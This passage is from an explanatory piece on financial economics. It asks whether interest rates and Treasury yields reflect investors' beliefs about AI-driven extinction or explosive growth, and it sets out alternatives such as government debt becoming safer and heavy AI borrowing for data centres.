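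It is much harder to say what investors were thinking. In the simplest model, the average release either lowered the consumption growth they expected by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. "Extreme outcome" here covers both extinction and a paradise in which nobody needs money, so investors might have become less afraid of the first or less hopeful about the second. The optimistic reading, that they became less afraid of extinction, is hard to reconcile with interest rates. If the effects were permanent, 30 releases would have reduced the estimated annual chance of extinction by about 3 percentage points. That estimate would have had to start at 3% or more, which is hard to reconcile in the simple formula with a real rate that averaged 0.7% in 2022.

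Other explanations don't involve fear or hope about humanity's future. Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI may make American government debt safer, because faster growth would improve the government's finances. Investors would then accept a lower return. AI could also shift income towards rich households, which save more of it and buy more bonds. Either way, yields could fall even as investors became more optimistic about growth.

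Long-term yields were nevertheless at multiyear highs by September 2026, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). This is the rise predicted if investors expect doom or explosive growth, but heavy borrowing could also cause it without any change in investors' views on whether AI is dangerous. AI companies were borrowing enormous sums to build data centres, and Fortune (2026) reported an argument that their bonds were drawing money away from government debt and so pushing up its yields. The Dallas Fed (2026) had estimated that this borrowing would likely be about an eighth of the comparable supply from the US Treasury, and MSCI saw limits to how much it could explain. The government was also running a deficit of almost $2 trillion a year, as a speaker noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*
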